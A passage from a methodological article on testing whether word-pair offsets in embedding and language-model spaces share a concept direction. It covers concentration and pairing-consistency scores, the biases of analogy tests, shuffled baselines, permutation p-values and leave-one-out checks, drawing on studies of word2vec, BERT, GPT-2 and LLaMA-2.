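The hero/heroine offset makes up 225 of the 300 units of squared length in the example. It pulls the raw mean towards itself, so its cosine with that mean is 0.87, compared with 0.22 for uncle/aunt. After normalisation, both cosines are 0.6. In a list of ten or twenty pairs, a single long offset can determine most of the concept direction, and it may be long for a reason unrelated to the concept, such as one of the two words being rare.

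Park and colleagues' definition allows offsets to differ in length as long as they lie on one ray, so a test of that definition should normalise the offsets before computing their variance. Otherwise, differences in length increase the variance even when the directions are identical. For example, the offsets (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0.5, 0) lie on one ray, but their variance is 34% of their mean squared length.

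There are two reasons to keep the raw offsets as well. First, someone who plans to add one fixed vector to the model's activations needs to know whether the offsets have similar lengths, since a vector in the right direction can be too short for some pairs and too long for others. Second, very short offsets are less reliable estimates of the direction. Suppose every offset has a component of length 2 perpendicular to the concept direction, but one pair's offset extends 4 units along that direction and another's only 1. Their cosines with the true direction are 0.89 and 0.45. Normalising gives both offsets the same weight in the average, while the raw mean gives more weight to the longer one, which is better aligned.

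Normalising the offsets also makes their mean depend on how the words are matched up, because the matching determines the length each offset is divided by. The raw mean is the same for any matching.

Normalising the offsets before averaging matters most when their lengths vary widely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured the lengths of 500 activation differences for each of the 36 behaviours from the steering experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Within each behaviour, the lengths were roughly bell-shaped in distribution, with a spread that was small relative to the mean. Normalising these differences should barely change the direction of their average. Word offsets may vary more in length, and computing both the raw and normalised concept directions takes only one extra line of code. If the cosine between the two is well below 1, a few long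 offsets are probably responsible.

### The mean cosine depends on the number of pairs

The gap between 0.147 and 0.60 follows from a formula that Fournier and colleagues derive. Write ū for the average of the unit offsets, so that the concept direction is ū/|ū|. Then:

```
mean cosine to the direction
   =  (1/N) Σ uⱼ·ū / |ū|
   =  ū·ū / |ū|
   =  |ū|

|ū|²  =  (1/N²) [ Σ uᵢ·uᵢ  +  Σ uᵢ·uⱼ over i ≠ j ]
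      =  (1/N²) [ N  +  N(N−1) × score ]
      =  1/N  +  (N−1)/N × score

mean cosine  =  √( 1/N + (N−1)/N × score )
```

The first three lines show why the mean cosine to the direction always equals the length of the averaged unit offset. The 1/N in the result comes from each offset's dot product with itself, because every offset is part of the average it is compared with.

If the offsets have nothing in common and the score is 0, the mean cosine is therefore still √(1/N). This is 0.14 for 50 pairs, the number in each BATS relation, and 0.30 for 11 pairs, the number Park and colleagues had for male⇒female. For the four pairs in the example it is 0.5, so their 0.60 is only 0.10 higher than it would be if they had nothing in common. The averaged unit offset also has the highest mean cosine with these particular offsets of any direction. Both facts push the mean cosine up in small samples.

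The square root makes weak alignment look stronger too. With 50 pairs, the score of 0.295 for inflections in word2vec becomes a mean cosine of 0.56, and the score of 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms becomes 0.22.

Researchers still use the mean cosine without removing this floor. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) takes the offset between two concepts in each language of NLLB-200, a translation model, and defines "offset consistency" as the mean cosine between these offsets and their average over languages. With the 29 languages used in one of its illustrations, offsets with no shared direction would still score about 0.19. A reader can convert such a score into a concentration score by solving the formula, if the paper gives N and the offsets were normalised before averaging. Comparing each offset with the average of the others also removes the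 floor.

The concentration score does not have this bias. If the pairs are drawn independently from a larger population, its expected value is the same with 10 pairs as with 1,000, although it varies more with 10. It is therefore better for comparing concepts with different numbers of pairs.

### A common part plus noise

What does a score of 0.3 say about the offsets themselves? The simplest model that answers this treats each offset as the sum of a common part c, the same for all pairs, and a noise part e that is independent from pair to pair:

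oᵢ = c + eᵢ

Scale the offsets so that their mean squared length is 1, and let r be the shared fraction, the share of squared length that lies along the common direction. (This r is a number, unlike the leftover vector r in the earlier log-odds formula.) The squared length of c is then r and the mean squared length of the noise is 1 − r. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to c, so their dot products are close to zero and drop out:

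```
two offsets:               oᵢ·oⱼ  ≈  c·c  =  r
one offset and c:          c·oᵢ / |c|  ≈  r / √r  =  √r

mean of n offsets:         ō  =  c + ē,    with |ē|² ≈ (1−r)/n
cosine of ō with c:        √r / √( r + (1−r)/n )
                           =  √( nr / (nr + 1 − r) )
```

Only the last cosine rises with n, because only the mean has its noise averaged out.

| Shared fraction r | Cosine between two offsets | Cosine of one offset with the true direction | Mean of 11 offsets | Mean of 30 offsets |
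|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The row for 0.3 is close to the inflections in word2vec. A direction estimated from thirty pairs would have a cosine of 0.96 with the true common direction. But a typical offset is still 57 degrees away from the common direction, and 70% of its squared length is perpendicular to it. Collecting more pairs would bring the 0.96 closer to 1, but it would not make the offsets more parallel.

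Showing that a concept has a well-determined direction therefore doesn't show that the offsets point in that direction, though evidence for the first claim is often presented as evidence for the second. A researcher might compute the direction from two separate sets of 30 pairs, find a cosine of 0.93 between the results, and conclude that the concept is one direction. But the model predicts that cosine when r = 0.3. The two estimates have found a part that the offsets share, but most of each offset remains unexplained.

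If context vectors varied equally in all directions, the shared fraction r would equal both the share of variance in a pair's log-odds due to the common part and the correlation between two pairs' log-odds across contexts. Real context vectors vary more in some directions than in others, but the correlation between two pairs' log-odds is always the cosine between their offsets under the inner product defined by the covariance of the context vectors. Averaging these correlations over all pairs of offsets therefore gives a coordinate-free concentration score.

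### Checking the model against data

Braun tested how quickly the mean activation difference settles as the sample grows. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun compared the mean of random subsets of the 500 differences with the mean of all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity between the two means was above 0.9 with 100 differences and above 0.95 with 150.

The thesis also compared the length of the individual differences with the length of their mean. For the behaviours that steering changed most effectively, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean. For those it changed least, the ratio was above four. Because the lengths within a behaviour are similar, these ratios translate into averaged unit offsets with lengths of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, and hence into concentration scores of about 0.25 and less than about 0.06. With r = 0.06, the model predicts cosines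 of 0.93 for 100 differences and 0.95 for 150, in good agreement with Braun's curves. (The subsets were part of the full 500, which raises the measured cosines slightly.)

So a few hundred offsets yield a stable mean even when they are nearly at right angles to each other, because the mean's stability depends on the number of offsets as much as on how parallel they are.

A stable mean may also reflect something other than the behaviour being tested. Braun repeated the procedure with prompts that contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, without a prefilled answer. The means then converged much faster, and for most behaviours ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full mean. But all the pairs for a behaviour contained the same two opposing instructions, so part of what they shared was probably the effect of those instructions. Across Braun's seven prompt formats,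 the means for the same behaviour had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Each format can therefore have its own well-determined direction, and high concentration under one format does not show that its direction represents the behaviour in general.

Noise in the estimated directions also limits comparisons between concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which builds vectors for mathematical concepts from texts, reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers. Split-half reliability is the agreement between vectors computed from the two halves of the data. At that reliability, estimates for two concepts with exactly the same true direction would have an expected cosine of only about 0.70. For word offsets, the model predicts a cosine of nr/(nr + 1 − r) between two estimates from n pairs each. With r = 0.3 and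 five pairs in each half, that is 0.68. So for a researcher with 11 male/female pairs, a cosine of 0.7 between two concept directions does not prove that the concepts differ.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the noise is independent. In the four-offset example, 36% of each offset's squared length lies along the first axis, but the score is only 0.147 because the noise terms come in opposite pairs, which produce two negative cosines. Dependent noise can also raise the score. If half of the pairs are royal titles and share an extra "royal" component, that component makes their offsets more parallel to each other but not to those of the other half.

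The distribution of the cosines can reveal such problems when the mean does not, so a histogram of all the cosines should accompany the mean. With r = 0.3 and noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, nearly all the cosines between offsets should fall between 0.26 and 0.34. A much wider spread means that the noise is concentrated in fewer dimensions, that some pairs carry more of the concept than others, or that the offsets in some groups of pairs have something else in common. To tell these explanations apart, it is necessary to look at the principal components of the offsets, the directions along which they vary most.

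### What the analogy test measures instead

The analogy test looks like a shortcut to all this, but the angle between offsets is only one part of its score. Leaving out the division by lengths, Fournier and colleagues split the score as follows:

```
(king + woman − man)·queen
   =  king·queen                         closeness of the pair
   +  (woman − man)·(queen − king)       agreement of the offsets
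   +  (woman − man)·king                 the same for every answer
```

Only the middle term concerns whether the offsets are parallel. In word2vec, it was positive for every BATS relation but almost always smaller than the closeness term.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They showed that, for word vectors of length 1, the test picks the word that maximises its cosine with "king", minus its cosine with "man", plus its cosine with "woman". Any one of these three similarities can dominate the sum. When they tested for the word that relates to Baghdad as England relates to London, the result was Mosul, an Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Iraq was slightly closer to England than Mosul was (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul was closer to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and that larger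 difference decided the outcome.

The test also works only because it excludes the three input words as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction and found that the nearest word was the starting word, here "king", in 93% of cases, and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same tendency on BATS and suggested that the offset is usually too small to move the starting point to a different word. Fournier and colleagues disagree, because in word2vec the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. They argue that the test fails without the exclusion because the offsets point in different directions.

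A short calculation supports them. Suppose that the word vectors have length 1, that both offsets have length L, and that the angle between the offsets is θ. Queen beats king as the nearest word if this difference is positive:

```
(king + woman − man)·(queen − king)
   =  king·(queen − king)  +  (woman − man)·(queen − king)
   =  −L²/2  +  L² cos θ
```

L² is a common factor, so the length of the offsets makes no difference. "Queen" is closer than "king" only if cos θ is above 0.5. A typical cosine is around 0.3, which is well above chance but leaves "king" closer. Fournier and colleagues report that allowing the input words as answers lowered word2vec's accuracy on inflections from 0.686 to 0.099. The unrestricted test therefore misses real but moderate alignment, while accuracy on the restricted test doesn't show how moderate the alignment is.

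Excluding the input words also causes errors when the right answer is one of them. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to white", which the standard test gets wrong because it cannot answer "white".

Linzen showed that much of the restricted test's success has nothing to do with offsets. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word was correct 70% of the time. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was correct 45% of the time, because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that almost any small movement ends up there. Reversing the questions to go from state to city instead of from city to state only flips the sign of every offset, so the cosines between offsets stay the same. Accuracy still fell from 69% to 17%, partly because a state has many cities.

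Rankings based on the test can also mislead. Of the three sets of word vectors Linzen compared, the one with the lowest overall accuracy had the largest advantage over the nearest-neighbour baseline, and so the best evidence of consistent offsets. Fournier and colleagues found a similar reversal on inflections. ConceptNet Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on an external knowledge graph, had lower accuracy than word2vec (0.360 against 0.686) but a higher concentration score (0.357 against 0.295).

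One could try to repair the test by matching directions only, choosing the word whose offset from "king" has the highest cosine with woman − man. When Levy and Goldberg did this, accuracy on two standard question sets fell from 54% to 9% and from 63% to 15%. These drops are weak evidence against a shared direction, because finding the one best word among nearly 190,000 candidates is much harder than showing that the offsets share a direction. Many feminine words lie in roughly the right direction from "king" without being royal. On a third set, where the task was to rank a short list of related word pairs, matching directions did better than the standard method (45% against 38%).

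Another weakness is that each question relies on a single offset, and averaging over a whole list of pairs protects against this too. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with ten different pairs of verbs, such as tell/retell and adjust/readjust. Only apply/reapply gave the right answer. The others gave "marries", "marrying", "fiancée", "betrothed" or "eloped", often by a small margin. Offsets with a modest common part and a lot of noise should behave this way, because any one of them is a poor guide to the direction that their average would estimate well.

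These criticisms have held up, and the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) repeats several of them. They also affect theories of why word arithmetic works. In one such theory, by Allen and Hospedales, king − man + woman works because "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this theory on a Wikipedia corpus by ranking about 100 million possible word pairs by how well they paraphrased pairs like "king" and "woman". The pair that the theory requires typically ranked in the millions. Fournier and Dunbar add that even a correct explanation of why the arithmetic succeeds might not explain parallel offsets, which contribute only a small part of that success.

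## Comparing the alignment with random and shuffled pairs

A concentration score of 0.295 is hard to interpret without knowing what the offsets would score if the relation under test were absent. A baseline provides this comparison by randomising some features of the word pairs and keeping the rest. The weakest baselines randomise nearly everything, so almost any regularity in the pairs produces a higher score. The strictest baseline keeps both lists of words and changes only how the words are paired.

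### Random vectors and random words

In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Eleven random offsets have 55 cosines between them, and the mean of those 55 has a standard deviation of 0.002. A concentration score of 0.01 would therefore be almost five standard deviations above zero, even though it corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees.

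Real word vectors also don't fill their space evenly. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* reports that a translation model's vectors for 101 basic concepts have 1,024 dimensions but vary about as much as points spread evenly over 39. Differences between randomly chosen concepts from this list should therefore have cosines that vary by about 1/√39, or 0.16. Using 1,024 instead of 39 gives 0.03, which would make many accidental alignments look remarkable.

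Drawing both words of each pair at random from the vocabulary corrects for this, because the offsets then come from the model's actual geometry. Fournier and colleagues found a score of 0.000 for such pairs in word2vec, which follows from symmetry. If both words come from the same pool, every offset is as likely as its reverse, so positive and negative cosines balance out. Random word pairs are useful because they give a realistic estimate of how widely the cosines vary around zero, which is how Park and colleagues used them in their held-out test on LLaMA-2.

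### Random sign flips

Another baseline keeps the true pairs but multiplies each offset by +1 or −1 at random, which swaps the two words in about half of the pairs. Each offset keeps its length and stays on the same line through zero, so only the consistent order within pairs, such as male to female, is lost. If the original offsets score far above the flipped ones, they share an orientation rather than just lying in the same few dimensions.

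Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, applied this test to retrievers, models that match search queries to documents by turning both into vectors. They subtracted the vector of each human-written passage from that of a version generated by a language model. In most of their datasets, the average cosine between these differences exceeded 0.108, which is three standard deviations for random vectors in 768 dimensions. Retriever vectors don't spread evenly, so the researchers also ran 1,000 rounds in which they randomly flipped the signs of the differences. They recomputed the average direction in each round, so the flipped differences, like the real ones, were compared with an average that included them. The real differences still agreed far better, both within datasets and across them.

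Individual pair differences can still deviate a lot from a direction that passes this test. In one dataset of Wikipedia passages, the differences had an average cosine of only 0.15 with the overall direction, and one passage that Huang and colleagues examined had a cosine of −0.22.

Sign flips also cannot detect a class shift. Offsets from countries to cities will align better than their sign-flipped versions no matter which city each country is paired with.

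### How much a class shift contributes

We can calculate how large the concentration score can be without any correct pairs. Call the first word of each pair the start word and the second the end word. Let D be the distance between the average start word and the average end word, and let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the start words and end words (the average squared distance of a word from its group's average). Let C be the average dot product between partners after we subtract each group's average from its words. C is positive if partners differ from their groups' averages in similar ways, as when "king" is unusually royal for a male word and "queen" is unusually royal for a female word.

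```
dot product of two different offsets, on average:   D²
squared length of an offset, on average:            D² + V₁ + V₂ − 2C

concentration score  ≈  D² / (D² + V₁ + V₂ − 2C)
```

The last line assumes that the offsets have similar lengths. If the matching is random, C is about zero, but the score is still positive whenever the two groups have different averages. Two groups that are 10 units apart and have a variance of 50 each would score 100/200 = 0.5 with random pairs.

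Fournier and colleagues measured this effect in word2vec by building several kinds of meaningless pairs from the 40 relations in BATS. They replaced the start words or the end words with random words. They combined the start words of one relation with the end words of another, for example singular nouns with past-tense verbs. They also kept a relation's own start and end words but paired them at random. The table gives the mean concentration scores.

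| Word pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random end words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| Mismatched relations of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Mismatched relations of different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Same lists, re-paired | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |

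Derivational relations include marry/remarry, encyclopedic relations include capitals and animal sounds, and lexicographic relations include synonyms and antonyms. For every type except inflection, at least one set of meaningless pairs scores higher than the true pairs. For example, random words paired with the end words of encyclopedic relations score slightly higher (0.204) than the true encyclopedic pairs (0.198).

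The formula explains most of this pattern. One coherent group is enough for a positive score, because its average differs from the average of the whole vocabulary. Random start words give higher scores than random end words in every column, which Fournier and colleagues attribute to the end words in BATS forming tighter clusters. They also suggest that mismatched relations score so high because their start and end words are farther apart, which makes D larger. For example, singular nouns are farther from past-tense verbs than from plural nouns.

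Mismatched lists show how much alignment any two coherent groups can produce, but the distance between their groups differs from the distance between the groups under test. Re-pairing the true words avoids this problem because it leaves D, V₁ and V₂ unchanged.

### What re-pairing changes

As the countries and capitals example showed, re-pairing does not change the average of the raw offsets, because every word enters the sum once with the same sign. Matching "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen" gives the same male/female direction as matching them correctly. So no later use of that direction, whether to read the model or steer it, can show whether the pairing mattered.

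The spread of the offsets can reveal wrong pairs. In the toy space, man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (4, 1) and queen at (4, 3), so both true offsets are (0, 2). Pairing man with queen and king with woman gives the offsets (3, 2) and (−3, 2). Their average is still (0, 2), but the cosine between the two offsets falls from 1 to −0.38, because each wrong offset also contains a change in royalty.

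Shuffling the pairs sets C to about zero and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. True pairs therefore score higher than shuffled ones only if the two groups have different averages and partners also resemble each other. Synonyms satisfy only the second condition. "Big" is close to "large", but the first words in a list of synonyms don't differ systematically from the second words, so the offsets have no shared displacement.

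The scores can also be used to estimate how similar the partners are. For inflections, the fall from 0.295 to 0.111 implies that partners share about two thirds of the variation within their groups. For encyclopedic relations, the fall from 0.198 to 0.170 implies that they share only about a sixth. These estimates are rough because they come from averages over many relations, but the difference between them is large.

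### The pairing consistency score

Fournier and colleagues turned this comparison into the pairing consistency score, which measures how well one can tell cosines between true offsets from cosines between shuffled ones. For one relation, the procedure is:

1. Compute the offsets of the true pairs and the cosine between every two of them. Fifty pairs give 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the start words in place and shuffle the end words, so that no word keeps its true partner. Compute the 1,225 cosines between these offsets.
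3. Compare every true cosine with every shuffled cosine, and record how often the true one is larger. This share is the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a single threshold separates two groups of numbers.
4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

For example, suppose the true cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the shuffled ones are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The true cosine is larger in six of the nine comparisons, so the score for this shuffle is 0.67. A score of 1 means every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one, and a score of 0.5 is what chance would give. A score below 0.5 means the wrong pairs are more parallel than the right ones, as in the earlier example with France, China and Canada.

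Where a word in BATS has several correct answers, Fournier and colleagues kept only the first. All their artificial sets had pairing consistency scores between 0.499 and 0.501, including those with a higher concentration than the true pairs. The next table gives the concentration score and then the pairing consistency score for the true pairs in six sets of word vectors.

| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
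|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.295 / 0.851 | 0.156 / 0.679 | 0.198 / 0.559 | 0.031 / 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.345 / 0.860 | 0.237 / 0.710 | 0.255 / 0.623 | 0.004 / 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.099 / 0.700 | 0.079 / 0.630 | 0.213 / 0.628 | 0.024 / 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.357 / 0.924 | 0.224 / 0.805 | 0.251 / 0.674 | 0.034 / 0.552 |
| BERT tokens | 0.217 / 0.821 | 0.178 / 0.632 | 0.151 / 0.569 | 0.016 / 0.517 |
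| GPT-2 tokens | 0.097 / 0.651 | 0.270 / 0.732 | 0.071 / 0.513 | 0.011 / 0.508 |

In word2vec, a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one 85% of the time for inflections but only 56% for encyclopedic relations. Encyclopedic relations have a higher concentration score than derivation (0.198 against 0.156) but lower consistency. In dict2vec, encyclopedic relations have more than twice the concentration of inflections, but their consistency is again lower. Most of the alignment among encyclopedic offsets therefore comes from the class shift.

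The last two rows are for the token embeddings of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer models. BERT's scores are close to word2vec's. GPT-2 has lower scores for inflection, and it is the only one of the six whose offsets are more consistent for derivation than for inflection. Its scores for encyclopedic and lexicographic relations are barely above chance. GPT-2 uses one table of vectors for both input and output, so these numbers also describe its unembedding vectors.

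Comparing pairing consistency scores between models requires care, because the scores depend on how widely the cosines vary as well as on the gap between the mean cosines for true and shuffled pairs. In word2vec, a gap of 0.028 for encyclopedic relations gives a score of 0.559. In a 4,096-dimensional model whose cosines varied by only 0.016, the same gap would give about 0.89. Reports of the score should therefore include both mean cosines.

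### Evidence from newer models

Fournier and colleagues published these results in 2020, and GPT-2's near-chance scores may not carry over to current language models, which are much larger. *[b] = [d]* (2026) cites their proposal to compare the directions of offsets, but it studies speech models, where the offset from [t] to [d] represents voicing. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such an offset captures a feature that defines a natural class of sounds or just a consistent phonetic difference.

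Recent studies of language models address the question only indirectly. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) used Park and colleagues' method to look for a part–whole direction in two 7B versions of LLaMA-2. It found coherent directions only for narrow groups, such as parts of vehicles or mammals, and the directions for different groups were roughly orthogonal. The paper concludes that similarity among the wholes explains most of the alignment. If so, matching each vehicle part with the wrong vehicle should barely change the cosines, and this would be easy to check.

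*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) used BATS to test whether a linear map can turn GPT-J's internal vector for one word into the vector for its partner. Adding a constant vector to the map generally helped semantic and encyclopedic relations more than morphological ones. This result fits the 2020 pattern, since a constant vector can represent a class shift, but it is only suggestive because the linear map itself can also move one group of words towards another.

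Analogy accuracy is even less informative. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that embeddings from two large language models beat older word vectors on BATS. With OpenAI's ada embeddings, the standard method scored 41%, and a variant that adds the average offset of a whole relation scored 45%. Re-pairing the words would not change that average, so the more accurate method does not use information about which word goes with which.

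### Is a class shift enough?

For male/female, the class shift is arguably the concept itself. Gender is a property of each word on its own, so "queen" is female whether its partner is "king" or "man", and going from "king" to "woman" is still a change from male to female. A displacement between the two groups is therefore enough to show that the model has a direction that separates female words from male ones.

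Pairs are still useful on this view, even if the later analysis ignores the matching, because they help a researcher compile balanced lists. If the male list contains "king" and "actor" and the female list contains "queen" and "actress", royalty and occupation cancel in the average difference between the lists. If one list contained kings and the other nurses, the average difference would include social status and occupation as well as gender.

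In the retriever study, a class shift was enough for a practical purpose. Huang and colleagues removed each passage vector's component along the average difference, and the preference of five retrievers for machine-generated text fell to between 13% and 68% of its original size. The correction worked despite wide variation among individual passages because it relied only on how the two kinds of passage differ on average.

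The capital-of relation is different because it links particular words, such as Paris and France. A class shift shows only that countries differ from capitals, and a score of 0.559 for encyclopedic relations gives little reason to believe that the pair differences also capture which capital belongs to which country.

For gender, a class shift is not always enough. The earlier example with queen at (5, 3) showed that a shared direction can mispredict the choice between "king" and "queen" if those two words also differ in a way that "man" and "woman" don't. A shift between the groups is enough to claim that the model separates male from female words along a direction. To claim that changing a word's gender moves it along that direction, we also need the right pairs to be more parallel than the wrong ones.

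A pairing consistency score near 0.5 does not always count against the second claim. Suppose a list contains only father/mother, dad/mom and daddy/mommy. Matching "father" with "mom" produces almost the same offset as matching it with "mother", so shuffling has little effect even if the true offsets are perfectly parallel. The test needs words that differ in many ways besides gender, such as "king", "uncle", "actor" and "boy". If every female word is also rarer than its male partner, the offsets include rarity under every matching, so even a high score cannot separate rarity from gender.

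### Calculating a p-value

The pairing consistency score is not a p-value, but the same shuffles can provide one. Choose a measure in advance, such as the concentration score, and compute it for the true pairs. Then re-pair the words at random B times and compute the measure for each new set:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true score) / (B + 1)

Huang and colleagues used this formula for their sign flips. Adding 1 counts the true arrangement as one of the possible ones and prevents a p-value of zero. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If 20 of the shuffled scores equalled or exceeded the true one, p would be 21/1,001, or about 0.021.

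The shuffles for a p-value should be fully random, so some words will keep their true partners (one per shuffle on average, whatever the length of the list). Excluding shuffles that contain any true pairs, as the pairing consistency score does, leaves only mismatched pairs to compare against, but the formula then no longer gives an exact p-value.

With very few pairs, the test cannot produce a small p-value. Four pairs have only 24 possible matchings, so p cannot fall below 0.042 however parallel the offsets are, while eleven pairs have almost 40 million. Sign flips give fewer distinct arrangements than matchings do, and flipping every offset at once leaves all the cosines unchanged, which halves the number. Eleven pairs have 1,024 distinct sets of flips, and five pairs have only 16, for a minimum p-value of 0.0625.

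A small p-value from the sign-flip test is evidence that the average offset is not zero, while a small p-value from the re-pairing test is evidence that the specific word pairing matters. Neither p-value measures the size of the effect.

### Why the cosines are not independent

The N(N − 1)/2 cosines between N offsets can't be treated as independent observations in an ordinary significance test, because each offset appears in N − 1 of them. If the pair "ant/black" doesn't belong in a list of 50 pairs, it lowers 49 cosines, and an ordinary test would count this one mistake 49 times.

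If the cosines vary only because some offsets are better aligned with the common direction than others, the true standard error of their mean is about √(N − 1) times what the usual formula gives, which is about 3 times for 11 pairs and 7 times for 50. Comparing true and shuffled cosines has the same problem. With 1,225 cosines on each side, an ordinary rank test would give a score of 0.559 a p-value of less than one in a million, although the data consist of only 50 word pairs.

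Re-pairing the words and recomputing all the cosines avoids this, because one misplaced offset affects as many cosines in the shuffled sets as in the true one. Shuffling the cosines would not help, because that again treats them as independent observations. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* compared distances in the model with differences in pronunciation for 321 pairs of related languages. An ordinary test, which treats the pairs as independent, gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Shuffling whole languages within their subfamilies gave 0.0001, the smallest value possible with 9,999 shuffles. The correlation was still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

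### Controlling for distance

The same paper shows how a class shift can make unrelated pairs score higher than related ones. Its offset consistency is the mean cosine between a concept pair's offset in each of 135 languages and the average of those offsets. This was 0.82 for fifteen related pairs, including fire/water and big/small, and 0.86 for seven unrelated pairs, including tree/red and stone/sleep.

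The reason is the same as for mismatched relations. Here the words for "tree" in all the languages form one group and the words for "red" form another. If the groups are far apart, the distance between them dominates every offset. The paper gives the approximation

mean cosine ≈ D / √(D² + σ²),

where σ² is the part of the squared length that varies between languages. This is the square root of the earlier formula, with σ² in place of V₁ + V₂ − 2C, since the mean cosine to the common direction is roughly the square root of the concentration score when there are many offsets. Across all 22 pairs, the correlation between the mean cosine and the distance D was 0.84.

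After the paper adjusted for distance with a regression line, the order reversed. Related pairs were on average 0.012 above the line and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it (p = 0.003). A second comparison used 15 new unrelated pairs that matched the related ones in distance and part of speech. The related pairs now had a slightly higher mean cosine even without adjustment, 0.82 compared with 0.78 (p = 0.045).

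The clearest result came from C in the earlier formula, rescaled to a cosine. It measures how similar the two words of a pair are after subtracting each concept's average over languages and each language's average over concepts. The mean cosine was 0.17 for related pairs and zero for the seven original unrelated pairs, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Man/woman scored highest, at 0.35. When a language's word for "man" deviates from the average, its word for "woman" tends to deviate in a similar way, so the deviations partly cancel in the offset.

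This evidence comes from a single translation model, and its offsets compare one pair of concepts across many languages instead of many pairs within one language. But the control can also be used with ordinary word lists. A researcher testing male/female could choose mismatched lists whose averages are as far apart as those of the male and female words, so that distance alone can't explain a difference in concentration.

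## Predicting held-out pairs

If male/female is a single direction, a direction estimated from some of the pairs should also fit the pairs left out of the estimate. The simplest test is to leave out one pair at a time. Leaving out whole groups of pairs is a harder test, and some concepts that pass the simpler one will fail it.

### The leave-one-out procedure

Start with n offsets in the chosen space and inner product, all in the same order (male to female, say). Then:

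1. Remove pair i from the list.
2. Average the other n − 1 offsets and scale the average to length 1.
3. Take the dot product of offset i with this direction. This is the leave-one-out projection of pair i. Dividing it by the length of offset i gives the leave-one-out cosine.
4. Put pair i back and repeat with the next pair, until every pair has had its turn.

Even unrelated offsets reach about 1/√n when the average includes them, and step 1 removes this floor. The table compares results with and without this step, using the signal-plus-noise model for offsets with a shared fraction of 0.3.

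| Pairs | Nothing shared, pair included | Nothing shared, pair left out | Shared fraction 0.3, pair included | Shared fraction 0.3, pair left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

With a shared fraction of 0.3, a typical offset has a cosine of 0.55 with the true common direction. Estimating that direction from an average that includes the pair being tested overestimates this cosine. Leaving the pair out underestimates it, because an average of a few noisy offsets is itself noisy. This error is safer, since it can't make unrelated offsets look aligned.

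Leaving a pair out of the mean can greatly lower its cosine when the list is short. In the invented example with father/mother, son/daughter, uncle/aunt and hero/heroine, each unit offset has a cosine of 0.60 with the mean of all four. Without father/mother, the other three offsets average to (0.6, −0.27, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.22 with the father/mother offset (0.6, 0.8, 0). Leaving out any of the other pairs also gives 0.22.

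The average of these results is essentially the concentration score, and the two are exactly equal if all the offsets have length 1 and step 2 skips the rescaling. But the procedure also gives a separate number for each pair, so a pair that doesn't belong in the list, such as ant/black among true counterfactual pairs, should stand out with a near-zero or negative projection.

### The experiment on LLaMA-2

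Park and colleagues applied this procedure to the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2-7B, using the causal inner product. The number of pairs per concept ranged from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive (he/his) to 63 for noun⇒plural (album/albums), with a median of 21 across the 27 concepts. Seven concepts, including male⇒female, had 11 pairs or fewer. For comparison, Park and colleagues drew 100,000 random word pairs from the vocabulary and projected each pair's difference onto each concept direction.

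Park and colleagues present the results as histograms. The projections of random pairs centre on zero, while those of the true pairs are strongly skewed to the right. In the main text they call thing⇒part "the sole exception", but in the appendix they write that "some concepts, such as thing⇒part," are not encoded in the unembedding space. They give neither a summary score nor a threshold, so readers can't tell whether one concept failed or several. Judging by eye is especially hard for the three concepts whose histograms contain only four, five or six true pairs.

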